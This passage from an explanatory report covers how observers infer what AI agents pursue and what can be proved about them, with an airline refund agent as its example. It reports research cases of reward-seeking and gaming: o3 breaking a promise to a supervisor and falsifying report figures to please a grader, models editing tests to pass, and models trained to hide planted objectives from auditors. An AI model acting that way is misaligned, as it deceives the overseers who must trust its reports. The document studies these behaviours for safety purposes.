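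Behaviour reveals even less about whether an agent believes its decisions are fair. Bellot and colleagues define the fairness gap as how much expected utility would change, in the agent's own model, if a person had belonged to a different group. If a decision works out well for 70% of a group, the gap could be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. The range always includes zero and is always 1 wide, so behaviour can't show that an agent believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are close to fair. The airline can still count how often each group gets a refund.

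Beliefs about harm are easier to limit. Here, a treatment harms a patient if the patient would have done better with the alternative. In the medical example, 40% of patients recover with treatment 0 and 40% fail to recover with treatment 1. Treatment 1 harms only patients in both groups, so a grounded AI must believe that treatment 1 harms between 0% and 40% of patients.

### Evidence that narrows the range

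Observing the agent in more environments helps if the agent is grounded in each of them. Suppose a hospital plans to fix both blood pressure and diet, and only 28% of patients already have both at the planned values, so the other 72% are unknown cases. If the observer has also seen an experiment that fixed blood pressure alone, and 70% of its patients had the planned diet, the unknown share falls to 30%. The second theorem of Bellot and colleagues combines such experiments by taking the best bound from any of them.

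Knowledge of causes also helps. The bounds become strictly tighter if the observer knows that, after accounting for some third variable, no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery.

Comparisons between short pieces of behaviour can also reduce doubt about the objective. Skalse and colleagues found that these can determine the reward for every possible step, if the data are unlimited and the mistakes in them follow a known formula. The mistakes help because they occur more often when two options are close in value. An observer could ask an agent to make such comparisons, but would have to assume that its answers reflect the same objective as its actions.

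Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for numbers in the network that represent a fact, change those numbers, and check whether the agent acts as if the fact had changed. This can reveal knowledge that doesn't show in an agent's behaviour because the agent plans badly.

### Recovering a world model from a policy

An observer who knows an agent's objective can infer some of its beliefs from the point at which it switches from one choice to another. Levine describes an agent that chooses between two treatments when a hidden factor determines which one works. Suppose the first treatment can work only when the factor is present and the second only when it is absent. An experimenter makes the factor present in a certain share of patients and tells the agent that share. If the agent switches to the first treatment when the share reaches 25%, it must expect the first treatment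 to succeed three times as often in patients with the factor as the second does in patients without it. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that performs well across a large enough set of such interventions must have learned an approximate causal model, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices.

A later result needs no interventions on the environment, only many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal as part of its input. The goal may require up to n sub-goals in order, or offer a choice between such sequences. The agent's success rate must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate on all these goals. The term "world model" has several meanings, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, but here it means the probability P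 of moving from one state to another after a given action. An observer can estimate each P from the agent's policy with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which one it pursues. One goal might be that at most k of the next n customers accept a new date, and the other that more than k do. The value of k at which the agent switches goals shows roughly how many acceptances it expects.

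For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 with 50 sub-goals and 0.03 with 500. For an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the bound on the error with 500 sub-goals is 0.002, which is twice the event's probability. So the agent may satisfy the theorem while knowing almost nothing about rare events.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell as the agents mastered longer goals. The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent can choose perfectly while its policy reveals nothing about the probabilities.

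The airline's agent probably does not meet the theorem's conditions. The agent must observe its environment fully and be able to get from any state to any other, but an airline may be unable to recover a cancelled seat. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, but the agent would still have to be competent at very long sequences of goals.

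This result is compatible with the medical example because the two concern different knowledge. Richens and colleagues recover how one environment responds to the agent's actions, but that does not always reveal which variables cause which. An observer needs this causal knowledge to predict what happens when someone fixes one of the variables. They show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

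### Is there a stable objective to infer?

There are good reasons to doubt that current agents have a single, stable objective. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy four consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising a utility function. One condition is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Richens and colleagues cite evidence that current agents do not satisfy such conditions. Some agents' apparent aims also change easily. Shao and colleagues tested a simulated customer-service agent that began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings after a single refund was rated well.

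Any behaviour fits some reward, so finding a reward that fits an agent's behaviour doesn't resolve this doubt. Richens and colleagues point out that an observer may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random.

However, Levine gives two reasons to expect agents to act more like maximisers. An agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with and less money, so competition may favour consistent agents. Developers also train agents with numerical rewards, which encode an objective explicitly. But he warns that an agent often does not adopt this reward as its own aim, especially in a new environment.

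An agent can also be highly competent without any lasting aim of its own. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the agent is given its goal as an input, and an airline's agent likewise takes much of its direction from its instructions. Such an agent's objective depends on the history h as much as on the model, and the airline may change that objective by editing the instructions.

The airline can test whether attributing a goal to the agent helps predict its behaviour, without settling what a goal really is. Suppose the agent often refunds ill customers, and the airline disables the refund tool in a test. If the agent then offers vouchers or asks a supervisor to pay, the airline could have predicted this by assuming that the agent aims to satisfy customers, but not from a list of its past actions. If the agent only repeats the failed refund call, that assumption has not improved the airline's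 predictions.

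## Which experiments show what an agent is pursuing?

Disabling the agent's refund tool is a small experiment that distinguishes an aim from a habit when both fit all of the agent's earlier behaviour. Larger experiments work the same way. The hard part is ruling out other explanations, such as the agent misreading the task, playing a role or following an ambiguous instruction.

### The coin that moved

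Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try actions and making the ones that earn reward more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues used it to train agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end.

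Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues an aim that its developers did not intend. The CoinRun agents still avoided the obstacles, so they had not lost their general skill at the game. But they might have failed to recognise a coin in an unusual place. The test also can't distinguish an agent that heads for the end wall from one that simply runs right, though moving the wall would. An experiment like this can only distinguish between objectives that its designers thought to compare.

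These experiments generally start with two objectives that would have led to the same actions throughout training. Researchers change something so that the objectives would lead to different actions, keep everything else the same, and count how often the agent follows each one over many runs. The change can be as simple as moving the coin in a video game, but with a language model, researchers often change something the model believes.

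### Pleasing the grader or pleasing the user

When companies train language models by reinforcement learning, a grader gives the reward. If the grader judges well, a model that tries to do what users want will behave identically to a reward-seeker, which tries to do what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's model o3, late in a training run that contained no safety training. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4.

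The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, chose that example because it is clear. A model's written reasoning is not a dependable measure of what it is pursuing, just as it is not a dependable measure of evaluation awareness. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt doesn't work well either. The model may disbelieve the statement or think it is a test, as GPT-5.5 did in one case when it rejected the grader's preferred coding style.

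The main experiment in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) therefore used further training to change what the model believed. A language model wrote thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another party prefers the opposite. The researchers trained one copy of o3 on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. None of the documents showed an AI model acting on the preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

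The first experiments used coding habits that hardly matter, such as single or double quotation marks. If f is one of the two habits, the measure is

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and the other party doesn't) − (rate of f when the other party wants f and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents need to include a second party with the opposite preference, because the measure failed in early trials that taught models only one party's preference. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that EU law required a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns what its grader likes might act on that preference because it assumes users share it. Stating in the documents that users want the opposite rules out this explanation.

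### What the o3 experiment found

The researchers tested four versions of o3 saved at different stages of one training run. They trained 36 separate copies of each version, teaching each copy about two of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the earliest and latest versions, whichever party the grader was paired with. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python problems but weaker and less certain on longer programming exercises.

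A second experiment used honesty instead of coding style. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task. These are the shares of about 300 runs in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
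|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it had learned anything from the documents. So the documents changed the behaviour of a model that usually broke its promise, by teaching it that the grader rewarded honesty so that it kept the promise, rather than making an honest model dishonest. The same pattern appeared in a test that pressured the model to falsify figures in a report to regulators.

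A gap like this would make the airline's test results less reliable. An agent that follows the refund rules because it expects a grader to check may stop following them when it decides that nobody is checking.

### Other explanations for the gap

o3 may have taken the promise for part of a game, or thought the supervisor's instructions were ambiguous. Both copies of each version had the same supervisor and task, so a general misreading would affect both and could not by itself produce the gap. It could still explain part of the 87%. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what changes the model's behaviour than of how often the model would break a promise to a real person.

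A more serious possibility is that the late version learned the documents better, or recalled them more often because it reasoned for longer. Højmark and colleagues checked these and several other explanations and found that none adequately explained the growth. The gaps between other parties also changed little, which is evidence against a general improvement in learning from documents. But a model that has spent longer in training with graders may recall documents about graders more readily, and a better memory for the grader's wishes is hard to distinguish from a stronger tendency to follow them.

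The researchers also tested the method against known answers by training three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the measure identified the right party for all three. On the other three tests, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that copy, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader. A measure biased towards the grader would give the same result, although a constant bias could not explain the growth during o3's training.

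Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained models on coding tasks they could pass by editing the tests, and these models provided a better check. On one coding habit, the average gap rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 points for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned cheating on tests, so these models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit tests.

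The design can't show why a model follows its grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or it might want approval to avoid being retrained for scoring badly. Both motives would lead to the same behaviour under supervision, but they could lead to very different behaviour once the grader no longer has power over the model.

The evidence about growth also comes from one training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a researcher writing as vigji repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Perhaps Olmo's training was too different from o3's to produce it, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model may only mean that the model did not adopt the beliefs. They had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the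 method worked. An airline can learn little from either result about the model it rents, which will usually have gone through safety training as well.

### Why training might favour reward-seeking

If training could be predicted, developers would have some idea of a model's objectives before they ran any of these tests. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts them from two things: how likely a motivation was before training, and how far the behaviour it causes leads training to reinforce it. One common form of reinforcement learning makes this exact. It maximises average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). If training reaches the best possible trade-off, then for two strategies A and B with rewards R_A and R_B,

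odds of A over B after training = odds before × exp[(R_A − R_B)/β]

Suppose A starts out a thousand times less likely than B but earns 0.1 more reward, and β is 0.01. The exponential is about 22,000, so A ends up about 22 times as likely as B. If two objectives always earn the same reward, training leaves their odds as they were in the starting model, which here is 1 to 1,000.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying which training pressures make a trait, such as a tendency to cheat, more or less common. The framework predicts that, with the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

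Suppose a developer trains a model for a million runs. If the runs are split evenly across 10 environments, the model has 100,000 runs in which to learn a trick that works in only one of them. With 10,000 environments, it has only 100. In both cases, a habit of working out what the grader will score highly can earn reward in all million runs.

This complicates the usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation. Developers could train the CoinRun agent with the coin in many different places, so that running to the end no longer earns full reward. That would keep the agent from learning to run to the end instead of to the coin. But an agent that seeks reward would also collect the coin wherever it lay, and varied training might even make such an agent more likely.

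The framework has reportedly been verified empirically across several training pipelines and models. This is evidence that it can describe how traits spread, but applying it to reward-seeking in the largest models is a large extrapolation. The o3 experiment doesn't test the prediction about variety, because it compared earlier and later stages of one run rather than narrower and more varied training. *Physics of RL* reached a similar hypothesis from a simplified mathematical model. In that model, reward-seeking can be very rare at the start and still dominate if training is varied enough, and the boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

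Even if the prediction is right, it doesn't distinguish reward-seeking from related motivations. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motivations that training would favour about equally. It adds that training is far from certain to produce any of them, because developers can change the training process so that the intended motivation earns nearly as much reward.

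### Looking for an objective that someone planted

The experiments so far compare objectives that the researchers chose in advance, but an auditor of a real agent has no list of candidates. To test how well people can search without one, researchers give a model an objective and ask people who don't know what it is to identify it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model on documents about supposed flaws in the graders that score chatbots. One supposed flaw was that graders prefer recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal this. The model also began to exploit flaws it had only read about, so it probably hadn't just learned a list of separate habits. Its behaviour is consistent with doing whatever it believes graders like.

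Four teams then investigated the model, and three found the objective. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing replies, and examined the model's internal activations. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but one failure is weak evidence. The successful teams had both the training data and the model's internals, so we can't tell which helped more. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a copy of the model for other researchers to test their own methods on.

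Automated auditors have not shown the same advantage from seeing inside a model. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an AI auditor 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it did not disclose when asked. Tools that read the models' internals sometimes helped, but the auditor did best with tools that only sent prompts. Some tools that produced good evidence on their own did not make the auditor more successful, which suggests that it used that evidence poorly. A skilled human team might use the same tools more effectively.

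An auditor can also report objectives that the model doesn't have. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rosu and Wang first rewarded auditors either for how alarming their findings were or for reporting the planted behaviour. Both rewards failed because the auditors learned to manufacture alarming results or to announce conclusions they had not established, and some pressured the model until it confessed. A model that confesses under pressure may only be acting out the role the auditor has given it.

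Two changes helped. A judge compared pairs of investigations of the same model instead of scoring each one alone, and half of the training used models with nothing planted in them. An auditor built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored 72.7 for audit quality, while the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0. The auditor also scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. It had learned to vary one detail of a scenario at a time and compare the replies, rather than push for confessions. The airline could test its agent the same way, using pairs of requests that differ only in whether the customer is ill, or only in whether the ticket is refundable.

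### Do planted objectives resemble real ones?

Rosu and Wang planted behaviours by writing them into the models' standing instructions, so during training their auditor practised on models that were playing a role. Its skill carried over to *AuditBench*, where the hidden behaviours came from further training, but results there depended heavily on how the behaviours were planted. Models that had learned a behaviour from documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples, and extra training against confessing made auditing harder still. A success rate on planted objectives therefore partly reflects how the researchers planted them.

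An objective that arises by accident may be harder to find, because nobody wrote it down and it may apply only in some situations. It could also be easier to find, because nobody has trained the model to hide it. We don't know which effect is larger. In an audit of a real model, there is no known answer to check the findings against, so if the auditor finds nothing, the developer can't tell whether the model has no unintended objective or the audit missed it.

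Evidence from ordinary training runs avoids the problem of planting but is less clear. Højmark and colleagues recount that Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, even though the prompts did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic altered the model's internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation was affecting what the model did. A model can be aware of a grader without pursuing its approval. Both findings required access to the models' internals.

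### Systematic or scattered failure

All these experiments look for an objective behind an agent's behaviour. Sometimes there may be nothing to find, because the agent fails in a different way each time. A standard formula separates the two cases. If an agent produces a number, such as the size of a payment, then over many runs

average squared error = (average result − right result)² + variance

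The first term is bias, an error that repeats, and the second is variance, the scatter across runs. Suppose the rules entitle a customer to €100. One agent always pays €120. Another pays €80 in half its runs and €120 in the other half. Both have an average squared error of 400, which is all bias for the first agent and all variance for the second.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) defines an AI's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance. It reports that in every task and leading model it measured, failures became more incoherent the longer the model spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size differed between experiments, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The paper concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

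A rise in incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is not enough to support that conclusion. If an improved model cuts its bias term from 300 to 50 and its variance from 100 to 80, its incoherence rises from 25% to 62%, although it makes less of both kinds of error.

There is a further difficulty with failures that either happen or don't. Let p be the failure rate on one task, and count a failure as 1 and a success as 0. The right result is 0, so the bias term is p², the variance is p(1 − p), and together they come to p. The share of variance is then

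p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p

So a rare failure on a task counts as almost entirely scattered, whatever causes it. One copy of o3's late version learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and it broke its promise 87% of the time, which gives an incoherence of 13%. Another copy learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and it broke its promise 9% of the time, which gives an incoherence of 91%. This measure classes the first copy's failures as mostly systematic and the second's as mostly scattered, even though the difference between the copies followed what they had learned about the grader. Repeating a task in identical conditions can't reveal an objective that affects behaviour only when conditions change.

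An agent can fail systematically because it misreads the same fare code every time, so a large bias does not prove that it has an unwanted goal.

If the airline finds a conversation in which its agent wrongly paid a refund, it can replay the conversation 50 times from the start. If the agent pays in nearly every replay, the airline should change one detail at a time, such as the illness, the fare code or any sign that someone will review the decision, until the refunds stop. It can then predict which other customers will get a wrongful refund. If the agent pays in only two or three replays, the airline should still try those changes, in case one of them makes the refunds common. If none does, the airline can estimate how many wrongful refunds to expect next month but not who will get them. A second check on each payment will then help more than a better theory of what the agent is pursuing.

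## What can be proved about an agent before it runs?

An airline whose agent proposes refunds can use a second check on each payment to stop a wrongful refund, even if nobody knows why the agent proposed it. If the check is ordinary code, the airline can also prove in advance which payments the check will allow.

Such a proof needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a specification. To prove that no refund exceeds the price paid, for example, engineers would describe mathematically how the refund tool works, state their assumptions about the booking database, and write the limit as a formula. The proof applies to the real agent only as far as these descriptions are accurate. A good description of the environment is often missing because, as Foster points out, agents act in surroundings that nobody has fully modelled for the task.

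### What Rice's theorem rules out

The airline cannot have a program that determines, for every possible agent, whether that agent could ever pay a forbidden refund. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers every property that depends on what a program does rather than how its code is written, as long as some programs have the property and others don't.

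To see why, suppose someone had built the checker. For any program P, we could write an agent that first runs P, cut off from the payment system, and then pays a forbidden refund. This agent pays the refund only if P finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

The theorem concerns a checker that gives the right answer for every program. Engineers can still prove that a particular refund tool rejects amounts above the price, because the tool compares the two numbers before it pays. They can also use a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", or accept only restricted programs, such as those without open-ended loops.

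Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about a language model that reads and writes a limited number of tokens. The obstacle is the number of possible inputs. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible messages of 1,000 tokens, and no computer could try them all.

### Model checking a refund agent

In model checking, a program examines every state a model can reach and works out whether, or how often, the model breaks the specification. For agents that act partly at random, engineers often use a Markov model, which has a list of states and a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other state, whatever happened earlier.

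Suppose a run has 50 steps. At each step, the agent has a 2% chance of proposing a forbidden refund, and a gate that reviews proposals misses 5% of the forbidden ones. The chance of paying a forbidden refund at any one step is then 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. Let xₜ be the chance of at least one such payment when t steps remain. Then x₀ = 0 and

xₜ = 0.001 + 0.999 × xₜ₋₁

Repeating this up to t = 50 gives 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. Software can do the same for models with millions of states. For larger models, engineers can sample runs instead, which is called statistical model checking.

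The result depends on the 2% rate, which applies to one version of the agent. If the airline estimated it from 20 proposals in 1,000 test steps, the 95% upper bound is about 2.9%, and the chance of a forbidden payment could be 7%. If an update to the model raised the rate to 10%, the chance would be 22%.

The airline could instead assume nothing about how often the agent proposes forbidden refunds. At each step, the model checker then takes whichever choice is worse:

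xₜ = max(xₜ₋₁, 0.05 + 0.95 × xₜ₋₁)

Proposing a refund is always at least as bad as not proposing one, so the worst agent proposes one at every step. The chance that at least one refund gets through is then 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

A bound on every possible policy still holds after an update, whereas an estimate for one policy is realistic but may become wrong. The bound is useful only if the rest of the system limits what any agent can do. The airline can lower the 92% worst case without learning anything about the agent. If the scaffold ends each conversation after three refund proposals, the worst case falls to 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. A gate that never misses would reduce it to zero.

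Even the 92% assumes that the agent chooses only whether to propose a refund, not what kind. If the real gate always misses refunds in foreign currencies, an agent that proposes one will succeed at once. The Markov assumption behind the 2% is also doubtful, because a real agent might try again after a refusal, which would make its chance of proposing a refund depend on what has already happened. Engineers could add a state for "the gate has just refused", but each added detail multiplies the number of states.

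### When the agent cannot see the true state

The refund agent can't see whether the person writing is really the ticket holder. A partially observable Markov model separates the true state from what the agent observes. The agent holds a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it by Bayes' rule. Suppose that 2% of people asking about a booking are impostors, that 60% of impostors give the wrong date of birth, and that 3% of real customers mistype theirs. After one wrong date, the probability of an impostor is

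0.02 × 0.60 / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.03) = 29%

If the model is right, this belief is all an agent needs from the history to act as well as possible. Dixon (2026), in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, therefore proposes checking an agent's beliefs, forecasts, actions and objective separately. If the agent pays an impostor, the airline could find out whether the agent believed the customer was genuine or paid despite estimating a 29% chance of fraud.

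Dixon tried this on an investment agent. Each month, a language model read market data and gave probabilities for five states of the economy. It gave "Crisis" an average probability of 55%, but by Dixon's labels a crisis occurred only 33% of the time. The agent still earned a better return for the risk it took than the five strategies it was compared with, although splitting the money equally produced faster growth. Checking only the agent's results would have missed the error in its probabilities.

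The evidence is thin, because nobody can observe the true state of the economy. Dixon made the labels from later market returns, and the reported frequencies are all multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests there were only about 18 labels. The belief in an "Inflation Shock" was 16.5%, against a reported frequency of 16.7%, but that close match probably rests on three months, and an agent that reported 16.7% every month would have been just as well calibrated.

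Dixon acknowledges that better calibration can't repair a wrong list of states. However much evidence an agent collects, it can't assign probability to a state that isn't on its list. The investment agent's "Crisis" state may combine several kinds of trouble. If the airline's model contains only "ticket holder" and "impostor", it has no state for a father asking about his daughter's booking.

### Combining guarantees for components

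Engineers often divide a system into components and give each one a contract, which states what the component assumes and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose agent contracts that hold with a stated probability. Their example is a care robot that visits patients' rooms. One layer checks the robot's plan against instructions and policies, such as not entering during rest hours. Another checks whether the robot is approved for the current situation, and keeps it out of a room where a medical procedure is under way. A third supervises its movements.

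For the airline, G₁ could be "the planned refund follows the rules", G₂ "the fare records are up to date" and G₃ "the payment goes through once, for the planned amount". The chance that all of them hold is

P(G₁, G₂ and G₃) = P(G₁) × P(G₂ | G₁) × P(G₃ | G₁, G₂)

If the airline knows only the separate probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, it can still use the Fréchet–Bonferroni bound:

P(G₁, G₂ and G₃) ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) − (1 − p₃)

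With probabilities of 99%, 98% and 99.9%, the bound is 96.9%. It doesn't require the failures to be independent.

The bound holds only if all the probabilities describe the same set of runs. If the database team measured its 98% on ordinary bookings, but the agent mostly looks up unusual ones, the airline can't use that figure in the formula. The bound also weakens quickly when the contracts cover single actions. With a 3.1% chance of failure per action, the bound for a run of 50 actions is below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

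Bensalem and colleagues sketch the design but do not test it. The open problems they list include estimating the probabilities from dependent runs, keeping contracts valid when conditions change, and handling several agents. These problems also affect ordinary tests, so contracts are better seen as a way to organise statistical evidence than as a replacement for it.

They also argue that a single layer can never be enough, because some of the necessary information only becomes available later in a run. This argument is convincing for a check that happens once, before the agent acts. A single component could check at every stage, but they would count that as several layers.

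### Proofs about the software around the model

The airline can prove more about its refund tool, because the tool is ordinary code. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) treat the AI as a source of arbitrary actions and prove that the software around it is safe for all of them. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and represent the AI as a procedure with no body, so the proof must hold for any action it could return.

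The same reasoning applies to a limit on refunds. Let c be the price of a ticket and r the total refunded on it so far, starting at 0. The tool pays an amount a only if r + a ≤ c, and then adds a to r. If r ≤ c before a request, then r ≤ c afterwards, whether or not the tool pays. The limit therefore holds after any number of requests from any agent.

The choice of specification matters. A rule that no single refund may exceed the price paid would still allow the agent to pay the ill customer €240 twice. An engineer could correctly prove that the tool follows this rule, and the airline would still lose money.

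Moon and Varshney applied their method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. They proved that an agent can read files only inside its assigned folder, call only approved tools, and take no more than a set number of steps. The proof covers four types of action, and extending it to wider interfaces needs more work. If an agent can run any command on a computer, a proof about its interface guarantees very little.

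The guarantee assumes that every action with an outside effect passes through the verified software. It doesn't cover faults in the operating system or hardware, or errors that arise when operations run at the same time. For example, two simultaneous conversations about one ticket might both read r = 0 and each pay €240. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend combining containment with a sandbox, which isolates the whole program from the rest of the computer. Their method can't establish whether an agent's statements are true, so a contained agent could still promise a refund that it never pays.

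AI models wrote the specifications and proofs for PocketFlow, but people still need to read them because a proof can be valid without showing that the agent is safe. The models filled in a template of safety properties, which did not always have a field for what the agent did. When the field was missing, a model that could see the agent's code left the nearest one empty. The safety property was then true only because it applied to nothing, but Dafny accepted the proof and the specification passed all three of the researchers' quality checks.

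### Proofs for 123 software libraries

An agent's tools also depend on libraries, code that many programs share. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such work has historically taken years of expert effort. This project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

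The researchers took fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to check for crashes, and turned the expected results into formal properties. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. The proofs show that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, for every input under 64 MB. There are more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ such inputs, too many to test. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

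These results hold for programs that do one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of the Linux operating system. The restriction to RISC-V is not fundamental. The security company Zellic has since published a proof covering a whole Linux program on the much more widely used x86 processors (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

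The proofs do not show that the libraries give correct results. A fare calculator that returned €0 for every ticket would pass because it would never crash. The proofs also do not show that Claude can verify every library it is given, since Anthropic published specifications that Claude failed to prove.

The proofs show even less about Claude's own conduct. Rocq checks each step, so people can accept the proofs without trusting Claude. For the same reason, the proofs are little evidence of how Claude behaves when nothing checks its work. Even if an airline ran Claude as its refund agent on fully verified libraries, Claude could still give the ill customer a refund that the rules forbid.

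Proofs can also improve the software that runs agents. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, recount that Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal model of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The work led to 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs, including errors that depended on timing. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but note that it doesn't prove the code correct, because a proof covers only its own model and specification. They work for a company that sells verification, but the empty field in the PocketFlow template supports their point.

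Translating ordinary rules into formal ones is still unreliable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. For example, a model could translate "within 24 hours of buying" as "within 24 hours of departure", producing a valid formula that states the wrong rule. Dantas and colleagues gave most of the main findings their lowest rating for certainty, so the exact percentages may not hold for other tasks or newer models.

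### Proofs about the neural network itself

A neural network is also a mathematical function, so we can prove things about it directly. One method tracks the range of values that each part of the network can take. Suppose a neuron computes 2x − y and replaces negative results with 0. If x and y are each between 0 and 1, then 2x − y is between −1 and 2, so the neuron's output is between 0 and 2. The software passes this range to the next layer and continues to the end of the network.

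The simplest version of the method can give ranges that are much too wide, because it ignores relationships between values. If two neurons both output x, their difference is always 0, but the method treats them as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors grow from layer to layer. More exact methods consider whether each neuron is on or off, but with 300 neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

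In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues analysed neural networks with 300 neurons each from a prototype system for avoiding collisions between aircraft. They proved, for example, that most of the networks they checked would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed. The annual competition for neural network verification tools has since included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the property to be proved was only that very small changes to a picture would not change its label.

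Proving how a language model will behave is difficult partly because these models commonly have billions of parameters. A requirement such as "Never promise a refund that the rules forbid" is also hard to express as a range of numbers, and customers can phrase a request in endless ways.

Some properties of a model's text are easier to prove. Moon and Varshney describe BEAVER, a tool that computes sound bounds, meaning upper limits that are never below the true risk if the stated assumptions hold. It works for rules that stay broken whatever the model writes next, such as a ban on revealing personal data. Suppose software examines the agent's most likely replies to one message. Complete replies without a card number make up 90% of the probability, and partial replies that already contain one make up 1%. The other 9% is unexplored, so the chance of a leak is between 1% and 10%, and further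 searching would narrow that range. However, the bound applies only to that message, and other customers will write different ones.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current methods could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced systems. The library proofs of 2026 don't change this, because they concern ordinary programs rather than the model that wrote the proofs.

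### Guaranteed safe AI

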